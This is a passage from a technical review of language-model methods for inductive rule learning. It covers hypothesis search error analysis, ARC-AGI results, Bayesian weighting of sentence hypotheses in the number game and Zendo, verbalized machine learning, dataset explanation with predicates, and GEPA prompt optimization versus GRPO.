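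A rule search can fail because no proposal is right, because the system discards the right one, or because it translates the right one into a faulty program. In the ARC experiment, GPT-4 proposed 64 rules per puzzle, and these included a correct one for 49 of the 100 puzzles. It then wrote a working program for 33 of those 49. Better proposals alone would not have solved all the remaining puzzles, since GPT-4 failed on 55 puzzles even when given a human-written rule.

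In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the stages separately with a newer model, GPT-4o. They rebuilt *Hypothesis Search* for 100 list tasks on which other researchers had already tested people. Each task has 11 trials. The system starts with no examples, predicts the output for one new list in each trial, and gains one example after each trial. Five runs of every task gave 5,500 trials.

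| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 64 proposed sentences is correct | 46.4% |
| At least one of the 8 condensed sentences is correct | 34.5% |
| At least one program passes all the training examples | 61.2% |
| The final program, or one of several tied for best, solves the new list | 62.0% |

Proposal was the weakest stage, though the average somewhat understates its performance because it includes trials with no examples or only one, where nobody could know the rule. Selection was the second weakest. The summarizer dropped every correct sentence in about a quarter of the trials that had at least one. Translation had caused much trouble with ARC grids but was almost solved for lists. When the summarizer kept a correct sentence, the system found a program that solved the new list in 96 percent of trials.

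In 37 percent of the trials where all the sentences were wrong, a program still gave the correct output for the new list. Some of these successes were luck, because a single list is an easy test. Parab and colleagues had a language model compare the successful programs with the true rules, and it judged 45 percent of the programs to be wrong. In this system, a correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the program implements the correct rule, and even weaker evidence that the sentence states it.

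When the sentence stating the rule was wrong, revising the code produced a program that passed all the training examples in only 4.3 percent of cases. Parab and colleagues infer that revision mostly fixes programming errors. Successful trials took about 50 revisions on average, and failed trials took 136.

On average, the system predicted 49 percent of the new lists correctly, close to the 52 percent people achieved. GPT-4o reached 36 percent when it wrote a program directly. Parab and colleagues attribute this difference to the sentences, which they say narrow down the programs the model tries. But the direct version wrote one program per trial, while the full system could make more than 250 calls to the model. Part of the advantage probably comes from the larger number of attempts.

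### Better proposals

If no proposal is right, sampling more helps only if they differ, but a model that answers the same prompt 64 times often returns the same idea in different words. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) therefore has the model first list several elementary concepts that might be relevant to the examples, then write a rule for each. For the lists above, the concepts might be size, position and repetition, so one of the first proposals would likely be about position. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* finds that, besides the examples, a model's prior assumptions about the task significantly shape its hypotheses.

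*HypoBootstrap* (2025) has the model build up to a rule in stages, forming hypotheses first about the objects in the examples, then about relations between them, and finally about the function that turns inputs into outputs. For a grid puzzle, it might identify a blue square and a grey line, notice that the square always lies above the line, and then propose that the square drops until it touches the line. The method checks the earlier hypotheses using the philosopher Clark Glymour's theory of bootstrap confirmation, in which scientists test one part of a theory by using other parts to interpret the data. It can also trace a failure to a mistake about the objects or their relations, which a loop that scores only the finished rule cannot do. *HypoBootstrap* outperformed existing methods on causal, conceptual, grammatical and abstract tasks.

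In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) use the language model to supply the vocabulary for rules rather than the rules themselves. One copy of the model reads some sample texts and suggests predicates, which are formal terms such as "blue", "small" or "in contact with". A second copy criticizes them, and a third translates every sample into facts that use these terms. A logic solver then searches for the set of rules that best balances brevity against errors. One result, in English, is that a scene qualifies if it contains a small blue piece in contact with a red piece. Having the model suggest predicates addresses Utgoff and Mitchell's problem of a description language that lacks the right term.

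The method is meant for data that contain mistakes. The propose-and-revise loop handles such data badly because it keeps revising its rule to fit every example, including the wrong ones. On List Functions, corrupting one of the eight example outputs lowered the accuracy of Qiu and colleagues' loop from 71 to 51 percent. People also did worse with corrupted examples, but their scores fell less.

Yang and colleagues used two artificial datasets of 100 descriptions each and flipped 10 percent of the training labels. Their method averaged 82 to 85 percent accuracy, depending on the language model, while Qiu and colleagues' older loop averaged 71 to 79 percent. Yang and colleagues' method did better only on the dataset in which relations between pieces matter, where it scored 77 to 81 percent and the loop scored 47 to 60. On the simpler dataset, about which shoes suit a business occasion, the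 loop scored 95 to 98 percent and their method scored 88. Yang and colleagues generated both datasets from logical rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well the solver would work on patterns that are hard to express in logic.

### ARC at the end of 2026

The original ARC puzzles have two successors. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid and a set of permitted actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game.

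On December 4, 2026, the foundation released the results of its annual competition, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 percent. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas, in early 2027.

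*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes two leading entries that scored 87.22 percent and 75.56 percent on the public leaderboards for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, respectively. Both resemble the loop of 2023, but the model now organizes more of the work itself. For ARC-AGI-2, several independent agents write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The hypotheses here are programs, and stating the rule in a sentence is no longer a separate stage.

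Written rules matter more in Frieder's system for the games. The system does not train any weights on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in text. Each agent tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files. The files preserve what the agent has learned when it reaches the limit on how much text a language model can read at once. Agarwal and Yamada, in *Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning for Large Language Models*, also store hypotheses as an explicit memory, because models often fail to find the pattern in a long, complicated record of experiences.

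Frieder credits the scores to many design and training choices together, so the scores don't show how much the written rules contribute. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more direct comparison in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the model's actions. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent on the public games with the standard harness of July 2026 and 95 percent with Schema. Schema also gave the model a second attempt, with more computation, at any game where it scored below 80, and kept the better result.

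Better memory could explain part of that improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model tripled its score once it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense it when it grew too long. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with an adapter that carries its reasoning from move to move. A model can therefore master these games without a harness that makes it write the rules as a program.

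*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With this harness, Astra scored 70.3 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5 to 49.8 percent. The lower scores suggest that the notes omit much of what the models had worked out. Astra and Argon may simply take poor notes, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent with the same harness.

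## Weighing many hypotheses at once with Bayes' rule

A rule search often ends with several rules that fit every training example. If the system keeps only one, it loses the information that the rules disagreed about new inputs, and its next answer may be close to a guess without the output showing it.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum measured this loss in the late 1990s with a task called the number game. He showed eight people one or more numbers from a hidden concept, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45", and asked them how likely other numbers up to 100 were to belong to it. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers similar ratings, slightly higher for those that resembled 16 in some way, such as 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0.

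A learner that averaged the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, accounted for 91 percent of the variation in these ratings. A learner that always kept the narrowest rule consistent with the examples accounted for 47 percent. The narrowest rule worked well enough after four powers of two, when one hypothesis had almost all the weight, but it generalized far too little after one number, when many hypotheses were still plausible.

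### A posterior over sentences

Tenenbaum chose his 5,083 hypotheses in advance. Most were ranges, such as "between 15 and 24", and the rest were mathematical properties, such as "square" or "multiple of ten". In Ellis's 2023 model, any English sentence can be a hypothesis. For a sentence C and examples X₁ to X_K, Bayes' rule gives

p(C | X₁, …, X_K) ∝ p(C) × p(X₁ | C) × … × p(X_K | C)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior, and the others make up the likelihood. To predict whether a new number x belongs to the concept, the model adds up the posteriors of all the sentences that include x:

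p(x belongs | X₁, …, X_K) = Σ over C of p(C | X₁, …, X_K) × (1 if x fits C, otherwise 0)

This sum has infinitely many terms, because there are infinitely many sentences. A proposer makes it finite. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, reads the examples and completes the phrase "The number is" 50 to 100 times. Ellis's model removes duplicates and gives each remaining sentence the weight

w(C) = p(C) p(X | C) / Σ over proposed C′ of p(C′) p(X | C′)

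where X stands for all the examples. Any sentence that Codex did not write gets no weight, so the approximation is good only if the proposals include the sentences that matter most.

The textbook method, importance sampling, would also divide each weight by the probability that the proposer generates that sentence, so that sentences it is likely to generate don't count too much. Ellis wanted to use GPT-4 as the proposer in a second task, but these probabilities weren't available for GPT-4. Removing duplicates is a rough substitute. On the number game, where the probabilities were available from Codex, removing duplicates matched human ratings slightly better than importance sampling did.

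### The number game for 16, 8, 2, 64

Suppose the proposer returns only three sentences. The model translates each into Python and runs it on the numbers from 1 to 100 to list the concept's members. It treats each example as a random draw from that list, so the probability of four examples under a concept with |C| members is (1/|C|)⁴. Ellis also allows a small chance that an example is just a random number, but the table leaves out this possibility.

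The prior here comes from the 2026 model of Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, in which each extra word in a number concept divides its prior probability by e (about 2.7).

| Sentence | Members | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 | Prior, e^(−words) | Posterior after 16 alone | Posterior after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "even numbers" | 50 | 0.00000016 | 0.135 | 25% | 0.1% |
| "powers of two" | 7 | 0.00042 | 0.050 | 65% | 80% |
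| "powers of two except 32" | 6 | 0.00077 | 0.007 | 10% | 20% |

All three sentences fit the data, but the four examples are about 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers" (the exact ratio is (50/7)⁴). Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller concepts the size principle. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) explains the intuition that drawing only powers of two would be suspicious if the rule were really "even numbers".

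The size principle also favours "powers of two except 32", which makes the examples (7/6)⁴, or 1.85, times as probable as "powers of two" does. The course notes *Bayesian Concept Learning* use the same case and object that this is not a natural concept. The examples are consistent with it, so only the prior can count against it. In the table, its two extra words reduce its prior by a factor of 7.4, which outweighs its better fit. But after 13 draws without a 32, its higher likelihood would cancel its lower prior.

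Murphy gives a similar example, "multiples of 10 except 50 and 20", in *Bayesian concept learning cont'd*. The prior is the inductive bias that keeps such a learner from overfitting, but counting words is a crude way to build one. If the proposer had returned the bare list "2, 8, 16 or 64", it would have narrowly beaten "powers of two". The list has five words, only two more than "powers of two", and its likelihood is 9.4 times as high because it has only four members.

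The weighted set gives graded predictions. After 16 alone, the probability that 24 belongs is 25 percent, which is the weight of "even numbers". After all four examples, that probability falls to 0.1 percent, while the probability that 32 belongs is 80 percent, because the sentence that excludes 32 still has a fifth of the weight. A system that had kept only "powers of two" would have been certain that 32 belongs.

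### Fitting the prior to people

Ellis compared two priors. The pretrained prior is the probability that a small open language model assigns to the sentence. For the tuned prior, another network turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and a weighted sum of these numbers determines the prior. Ellis fitted the weights θ to human judgements by maximizing

Σ [ r log p_θ + (1 − r) log(1 − p_θ) ]

where r is people's average rating for a test number, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p_θ is the model's averaged prediction. Nobody has to write down a rule for this training, because the formula compares only the predictions. The sentences remain readable, but 384 fitted weights now determine which sentences the model prefers, and a reader cannot look at those weights and see the preference.

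With 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior matched the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants reasonably well. The tuned prior matched them very closely on ratings that Ellis had held out from the fitting. The match was much worse when the hypotheses were Python programs instead of sentences, even with a tuned prior. It was also poor when the proposer wrote sentences without seeing the examples.

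DreamCoder, a system that learns programs in a purpose-built language, did worse than Ellis's model even though it considered about 10,000 hypotheses. Ellis attributes the difference partly to training, since DreamCoder was trained to explain the number sets, while the tuned prior was trained to predict the ratings. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using English instead of code.

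The second, larger task used data from an earlier study in which 1,596 people learned 112 logical concepts from batches of one to five shapes. For each batch, they chose the shapes they thought were "wudsy", an invented word, and then saw the right answer. One concept was the equivalent of "valedictorian", the single best item in a group. Ellis's model, with GPT-4 proposing 100 sentences per batch, accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's responses, and its accuracy came within 3 percent of theirs. GPT-4 alone did worse on both measures. Tuning the prior was essential here because the pretrained prior was too sensitive to how a sentence was phrased, and complex concepts can be phrased in many ways.

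The main competitor searched through formulas built from 28 logical operations chosen by the dataset's creator. It made about a billion proposals in total and matched people slightly less well than Ellis's model. Ellis then tested two concepts that those operations could not express, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen new participants learned the majority concept in two batches and the minority concept in three, while Ellis's model needed two batches and four. The formula-based system could not learn either concept, which is the limitation Utgoff and Mitchell described.

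### Revising the set as evidence arrives

In the shapes task, Ellis's model requests new sentences after every batch and weighs them together with all the old ones, so the pool keeps growing. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, keep the pool small with sequential Monte Carlo, a method for tracking a posterior with a limited number of samples, or particles. Here each particle is a sentence. After each new observation:

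1. A language model reads the whole set and rewrites the sentences that explain the data worst. The best ones stay as they are.
2. The system reweights each sentence by its prior and its fit to everything observed so far, and corrects for how likely the language model was to propose it.
3. The system draws a new set of the same size at random, in proportion to the weights. Probable sentences tend to appear several times, and improbable ones tend to disappear.

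If the old weights represent the old posterior correctly on average, the new weights provably do the same for the new posterior. This holds on average over many runs, so a single run with a few particles can still lose the correct hypothesis.

With few particles, the order of the examples can affect the result. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior for any order, because it multiplies the same likelihoods. Order also affects people's conclusions. When they see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, they tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that hypothesis, although the later numbers suggest multiples of three. When 31 comes second to last, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception.

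Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues reproduced both patterns with particles that each combine a sentence and a Python program. A small set of particles fills up with variations on "around 30", and later revisions start from those. In the human experiment, people who had to memorize three other numbers at the same time stuck more firmly to their first idea. The researchers imitated this load by cutting the particles from 70 to 20.

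They also applied the model to 250 list functions, including the 100 that Parab and colleagues used. An earlier system for these tasks searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example, in a language built for the purpose. The 2026 model made five proposals and predicted much more accurately which functions people find hard. The researchers also compared how accuracy rose from one example to the next on 100 of the functions. Their model came closest to the human learning curve on 70 of them. The older system and a version of the new model that processed all the examples at once each came closest on about half of the other 30.

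They used GPT-4 and avoided reasoning models, reasoning that training a model to give a single best answer makes it less useful for generating many plausible guesses. The results therefore show how the method works with an older model proposing hypotheses, and they measure resemblance to people more than skill at the task.

### Choosing the next experiment

A set of weighted hypotheses also indicates which observation would be most useful. For a possible experiment x with result y, the expected information gain is

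E over y of D_KL( p(h | data, x, y) ‖ p(h | data) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the posterior after the experiment differs from the one before it. The formula averages this over the possible results, weighting each by its probability under the current hypotheses.

Suppose a player of the number game has seen only 16, is considering the three sentences in the table, and may ask about one more number. Asking about 4 would gain nothing, since all three sentences include it. Asking about 32 would gain 0.48 bits of information, and asking about 24 would gain 0.81. The most a yes-or-no answer can give is 1 bit. The best question is the one that comes closest to splitting the weight evenly between yes and no. A system that keeps only its single best rule can't choose questions this way, because it has no competing predictions to compare.

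The 2024 experiments used Zendo, a game in which a player must discover a hidden rule about scenes made of coloured blocks. The player sees one scene that obeys the rule, builds seven more and learns whether each obeys it, then judges eight test scenes, four of which obey the rule. People scored 5.26 out of 8 on average, while guessing would average 4. The table shows the system's scores with strict rules, which it treats as always right, and with fuzzy rules, which it allows to be wrong sometimes.

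| How the system chose its scenes | Fuzzy rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| The language model picks a scene | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| A program generates a scene at random | 5.03 | 5.84 |
| The language model suggests scenes, and information gain selects one | 5.35 | 6.55 |

The language model wrote useful hypotheses but was worse than chance at designing experiments. Its suggestions did not produce the gain in the last row, since strict rules again scored 6.55 when the random program supplied ten candidate scenes and the system selected among them by information gain.

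A system can also use information gain to choose which questions to ask people. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues built a shopping assistant whose hypotheses are the products a customer might want, such as different brands of shampoo. A language model judges how well each product fits the customer's answer, because Python can't check that. The assistant's questions were more informative than those produced by ordinary prompting, and it was more likely to find the preferred product.

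### Fitting people and being right

Most of this research belongs to cognitive science, where a good model reproduces what people do, including their mistakes. That a model predicts human judgements is a different claim from the claim that it finds correct rules, and Zendo separates the two. With strict rules, the 2024 system beat people by 6.55 to 5.26, but explained only 10 percent of the variation in which scenes people got right, across ten hidden rules. With fuzzy rules it scored 5.35 and explained 57 percent. (The score adds up the probabilities given to the correct answers, so fuzzy rules lose points simply for being less certain.)

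More computation can also make a model less like people. As the 2024 system made more calls to the language model, its resemblance to people first rose and then fell. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues found the same pattern again in 2026. Ellis's model for the shapes task imitates forgetting by giving older examples less weight. When Ellis tuned the prior to be accurate instead of to match human judgements, the model did slightly better than people and resembled them less.

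A close match to human ratings is some evidence that a prior over sentences favours the distinctions people make. Whether those distinctions lead to the right answer depends on the task.

People can also succeed at a task without finding its rule. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026; first posted as *Hypothesis Generation and Inductive Inference in Children and Language Models*) analysed how 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys. The children were told in a video to match colours, but this worked only for the red box. The true rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box. Within five minutes, 66 percent of the children had opened every box, but only 15 percent then applied the true rule to new boxes.

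A model explained the children's progress best when it could invent new hypotheses along the way and attribute a failure to a stiff lock instead of immediately rejecting the hypothesis. It could open all the boxes using a separate guess for each, and it found the true rule in about 20 percent of simulations.

Qin and colleagues also had language models write the hypotheses as programs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed about ten particles to finish the task reliably, while GPT-5.2 could finish it with one. Ellis saw a similar trade-off in 2023, when a weaker open model almost caught up with Codex by making enough proposals. A model that proposes better hypotheses may therefore need less Bayesian inference. However, Qin and colleagues did not vary the number of particles systematically, and their prompts made the numbers on the keys easy to notice.

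One of GPT-5.2's final programs matched numbers if the key had one and colours otherwise, which opened all the boxes but kept part of the false rule. Qin and colleagues warn against treating the language-model version as a model of children, partly because it always tried the colour rule first, while 21 of the 100 children did not.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that an agent can predict accurately without learning the rule. It turns Zendo into a test with rendered images. An agent starts with one scene that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. It then builds scenes, predicts their labels, and may guess the rule after each correct prediction. To win, it must state a rule logically equivalent to the hidden one after seeing at most 30 scenes. The researchers ran a version of the 2024 method with four newer vision-language models, which accept images as well as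 text, and compared it with simply prompting the same models.

| Agent | Labels predicted correctly | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, sequential Monte Carlo | 76–81% | 14–27% |
| Direct prompting | 36–53% | 8–36% |
| People, on 6 of the 28 games | 54% | 73% |

The Bayesian agent predicted labels best but won at most about a quarter of its games. When the researchers replaced the images with exact descriptions, it still won only 23 percent of games with GPT-5.6 Terra, while direct prompting of the same model won 59 percent, so difficulty in seeing the blocks does not explain the agent's low win rate. The agent found only short, simple rules. The researchers suggest letting it join hypotheses with "and" and "or", and showing it more of the past observations when it revises. A prior that favours short sentences may add to the problem, because it penalizes complicated rules even when they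 are true.

The Bayesian agent also chose poor experiments. With exact descriptions, random scenes had an average expected information gain of 0.39 bits, while the agent's scenes stayed below 0.2 bits, even though it chose each one from ten candidates. In the 2024 study, by contrast, choosing scenes by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random. The calculation can only compare the hypotheses and scenes it is given, so it helps little if the true rule is missing or the candidate scenes are too similar. The agents in *Playing ZendoWorld* often repeated earlier scenes.

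These weak experiments may even have raised the Bayesian agent's accuracy. Each agent predicted labels for scenes it had built itself, and the label of an uninformative scene is usually easy to predict. Someone who always built the most informative scene would be wrong about half the time, which is close to people's actual error rate.

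## Text as the trainable part of a model

The Bayesian systems keep many sentences and weigh them against each other. A simpler approach keeps one text and revises it repeatedly, much as ordinary training revises a network's weights. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, training changes only the prompt θ of a frozen language model, the learner. Since gradient descent can't adjust words, a second language model, the optimizer, writes each new version of the text:

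θᵢ = f_opt( {xₘ, ŷₘ, yₘ}, θᵢ₋₁; ψ )

Here xₘ and yₘ are the inputs and correct outputs in a small batch of training examples, ŷₘ are the outputs the learner produced with the old text, and ψ is the instructions given to the optimizer. The learner is the interpreter and the optimizer is the proposer. In this loop the newest text always replaces the old one, whereas the rule searches of 2023 compared candidates and kept the better one.

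### Fitting a line in words

In one demonstration, Xiao and colleagues generated 100 points from the line y = 3x + 4, with x between 0 and 2 and a little random noise. Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was both learner and optimizer. The initial prompt described the task only as predicting one real number from another, so the learner guessed. For the input 1.26, it returned 1.27, while the correct output was 7.75. The optimizer then wrote an equation and revised it after every ten examples.

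| Step | Rule in the learner's prompt | Mean squared error on that step's ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 36.34 |
| 2 | y = 5.5x + 2.5 | 2.87 |
| 3 | y = 4.2x + 1.05 | 4.18 |
| 4 | y = 5.5x + 2.48 | 2.61 |
| 5 | y = 5.7x + 3.71 | 8.08 |
| 19 | y = 3.26x + 3.45 | 0.11 |
| 20 | y = 3.27x + 3.54 | 0.09 |

After step 20 the optimizer wrote y = 3.29x + 3.69. For inputs between 0 and 2, this line stays within 0.31 of the true one. A standard formula would have found a line at least as good in one calculation, but the system had no instruction to fit a line.

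The optimizer explains every change, which Xiao and colleagues count as an advantage, but their log shows that the explanations can be false. At step 4, the optimizer wrote that the learner's outputs were too small by about 1.23 on average, and it raised the constant from 2.48 to 3.71. The outputs in that batch were actually 0.63 too large on average, and the error tripled at the next step. The training recovered because later batches exposed the mistake. A reader of the log can see exactly which equation the learner was given at each step, but cannot rely on the stated reasons for it.

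### Results and failures

Xiao and colleagues compared the method with in-context learning, in which the same model received the whole training set in its prompt. They report the best of five runs for in-context learning.

| Task | Measure | In-context learning | Verbalized machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Quadratic curve | mean squared error | 62.96 | 2.38 |
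| Two separate clusters of points | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Two concentric circles of points | accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Chest X-rays with or without pneumonia | accuracy | 48% | 74% |

The classification tests were small, with 20 points for the clusters, 20 for the circles, and 100 X-rays. On the X-rays, in-context learning did no better than guessing. Accuracy improved further when the researchers added a sentence to the initial prompt saying that the images were X-rays for identifying pneumonia. The learned text then mentioned medical features such as acute infection instead of relying on general visual ones such as "uniform texture", though a doctor could check either version.

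The results varied from run to run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, five runs on the two clusters ended with accuracies of 100, 70, 100, 10 and 95 percent. On the quadratic curve, the same model's error ranged from 1 to 644. In some failed runs, the optimizer chose a straight line for curved data and spent the remaining steps adjusting it. In others, it wrote an equation without values for the constants, or moved from a good quadratic to a more complicated function that fitted the training points but failed outside their range. One X-ray run produced a description of a two-layer neural network without any weights, and when this did not work, the optimizer proposed adding more layers.

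Always replacing the old text is also a problem when that text is already right. For the two clusters, the first update gave a perfect rule, which classified points by whether x was above or below zero. The optimizer kept revising it, and the final text was a deep decision tree.

A good rule can still give bad predictions if the learner makes arithmetic mistakes. In the quadratic experiment, the prompt at one step contained the equation 2.2x² + 1.8x + 0.6. For x = −1.9 this equals 5.12, but the learner worked through the calculation and returned −2.42. The optimizer receives only a large error, and may change the equation even though it did not cause the error. Inputs with many numbers are also difficult. On a version of the cluster task, average accuracy was 87 percent with two numbers per point and 56 percent with ten.

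### Sentences inside a statistical model

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) use sentences that are predicates, statements that are true or false of a text, such as "is sports-related". A language model determines only whether each predicate is true of each text, and ordinary statistical methods handle the arithmetic.

For a predicate φₖ, let φₖ(x) be 1 if it is true of text x and 0 if not. Each predicate has a numerical weight wₖ, and together they define a probability distribution over the texts in a dataset:

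p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp( w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x) )

If "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3, a sports article in Spanish scores 3 and one in English scores −2. The model therefore makes the Spanish article about 148 times (e⁵) as probable as the English one.

Three kinds of model use the same building block. In clustering, each cluster has one predicate, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", and texts that fit none of the predicates go into a background cluster. In a time series, the weights change gradually, so the model can describe a topic that becomes more common over several months. In classification, each class has its own weight for every predicate.

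The weights are easy to fit once the predicates are known. To find the predicates, Zhong and colleagues first let gradient descent work on vectors, then turn each vector into a sentence:

1. A neural network converts every text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its content. Each unknown predicate also starts as a vector, and the product of the two vectors stands in for the predicate's truth value. Since these products change smoothly, gradient descent can find the vectors that best fit the data.
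2. The system sorts a sample of texts by their product with one of the fitted vectors. It shows the sorted list to a language model and asks what kind of text tends to come near the end.
3. The language model suggests several predicates. The system tests each one on the texts and keeps the five whose truth values correlate best with the products.
4. The system then improves the whole set. In each of ten rounds, it removes the least useful predicate, fits a new vector in its place, and turns that vector into a sentence.

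Andreas and colleagues faced the same problem in 2017, but their proposer had to generate sentences from the examples alone. In this method, the vector first indicates what the missing sentence should pick out.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on datasets for which they already knew the right predicates. In the classification set, for example, each of 20 classes contained news articles with the same topic, place and language. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the right texts a learned predicate picks out with how few wrong ones it includes. A score of 1 means the learned and known predicates are true of exactly the same texts.

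| Method | Clustering, five datasets | Time series, four datasets | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes predicates directly from sample texts | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Vectors turned into sentences once, with no later rounds | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Ten rounds, but candidates chosen without the vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

On a set of encyclopedia articles, the method learned "schools" for "school", with an F1 of 0.97, but only "music" for "artist", with an F1 of 0.37. For both "animal" and "plant", the closest match was "a specific species of plant or animal". Predicates with different meanings could still score high. "A political figure" picked out almost the same articles as "politics" (0.96), although GPT-4 rated the two as merely related. Similarly, reversing and swapping give the same result on lists of two numbers. The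 two predicates would pick out different articles in a dataset that included articles about elections or laws.

Zhong and colleagues also applied the classification model to users' votes between answers from two chatbots. They found that people preferred Llama-3-70B on open-ended questions and Claude 3 Opus on questions that were technical or contained code, which agreed with a manual analysis by the site that collected the votes. A reader can inspect the whole model because it consists of three sentences and their weights. However, the method is slow because a language model has to judge every candidate predicate on every text. Some of the resulting predicates also repeat each other.

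### GEPA: reflection, mutation and selection

Most prompt optimization has a more practical aim, which is to make an existing application work better. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method for applications in which a language model may search for documents, call tools or pass its output to another model, with a separate prompt for each stage. GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt for each stage, and repeats these steps:

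1. It takes a candidate from the pool and runs the application on a few training tasks, recording the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
2. A scoring program returns a number for each run and, where possible, written feedback, such as an error message or a list of requirements that the answer failed to meet.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call the reading reflection and the revision a mutation.
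4. The application runs on the same tasks with the new prompt. If the average score has risen, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

GEPA chooses the next candidate to revise from a set called the Pareto front. This set contains every candidate that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another candidate does at least as well on every task and better on some. Always revising the candidate with the best average score tends to waste the budget on small changes to a single idea. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A solves task 1 as well as tasks 2 and 3. It keeps B, which may contain a useful idea that A lacks. It then chooses at random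 in proportion to the number of tasks on which each remaining prompt has the best score, so on average it revises A three times out of four and B once.

On four tasks, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the system always revised the best candidate.

One of the applications answers questions that require facts from more than one document. The original prompt for its second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is more than a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

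### Prompts compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt a task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Both methods trained Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each task.

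| Task | Before training | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
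| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

The paper summarizes these results as an average advantage of 6 percent for GEPA, and up to 20 percent (both in percentage points), with up to 35 times fewer runs. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. In total, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO on average, and it used most of them only to check candidate prompts on the validation tasks.

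The two document-search tasks account for more than nine tenths of GEPA's total advantage. On the other four, its average lead is less than one point. GRPO barely improved the model on HotpotQA and made it slightly worse on IFBench, so a better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues mainly used a form of GRPO that trains only a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when they trained all the weights. GRPO won on AIME, though its six-point lead amounts to about two of the 30 problems.

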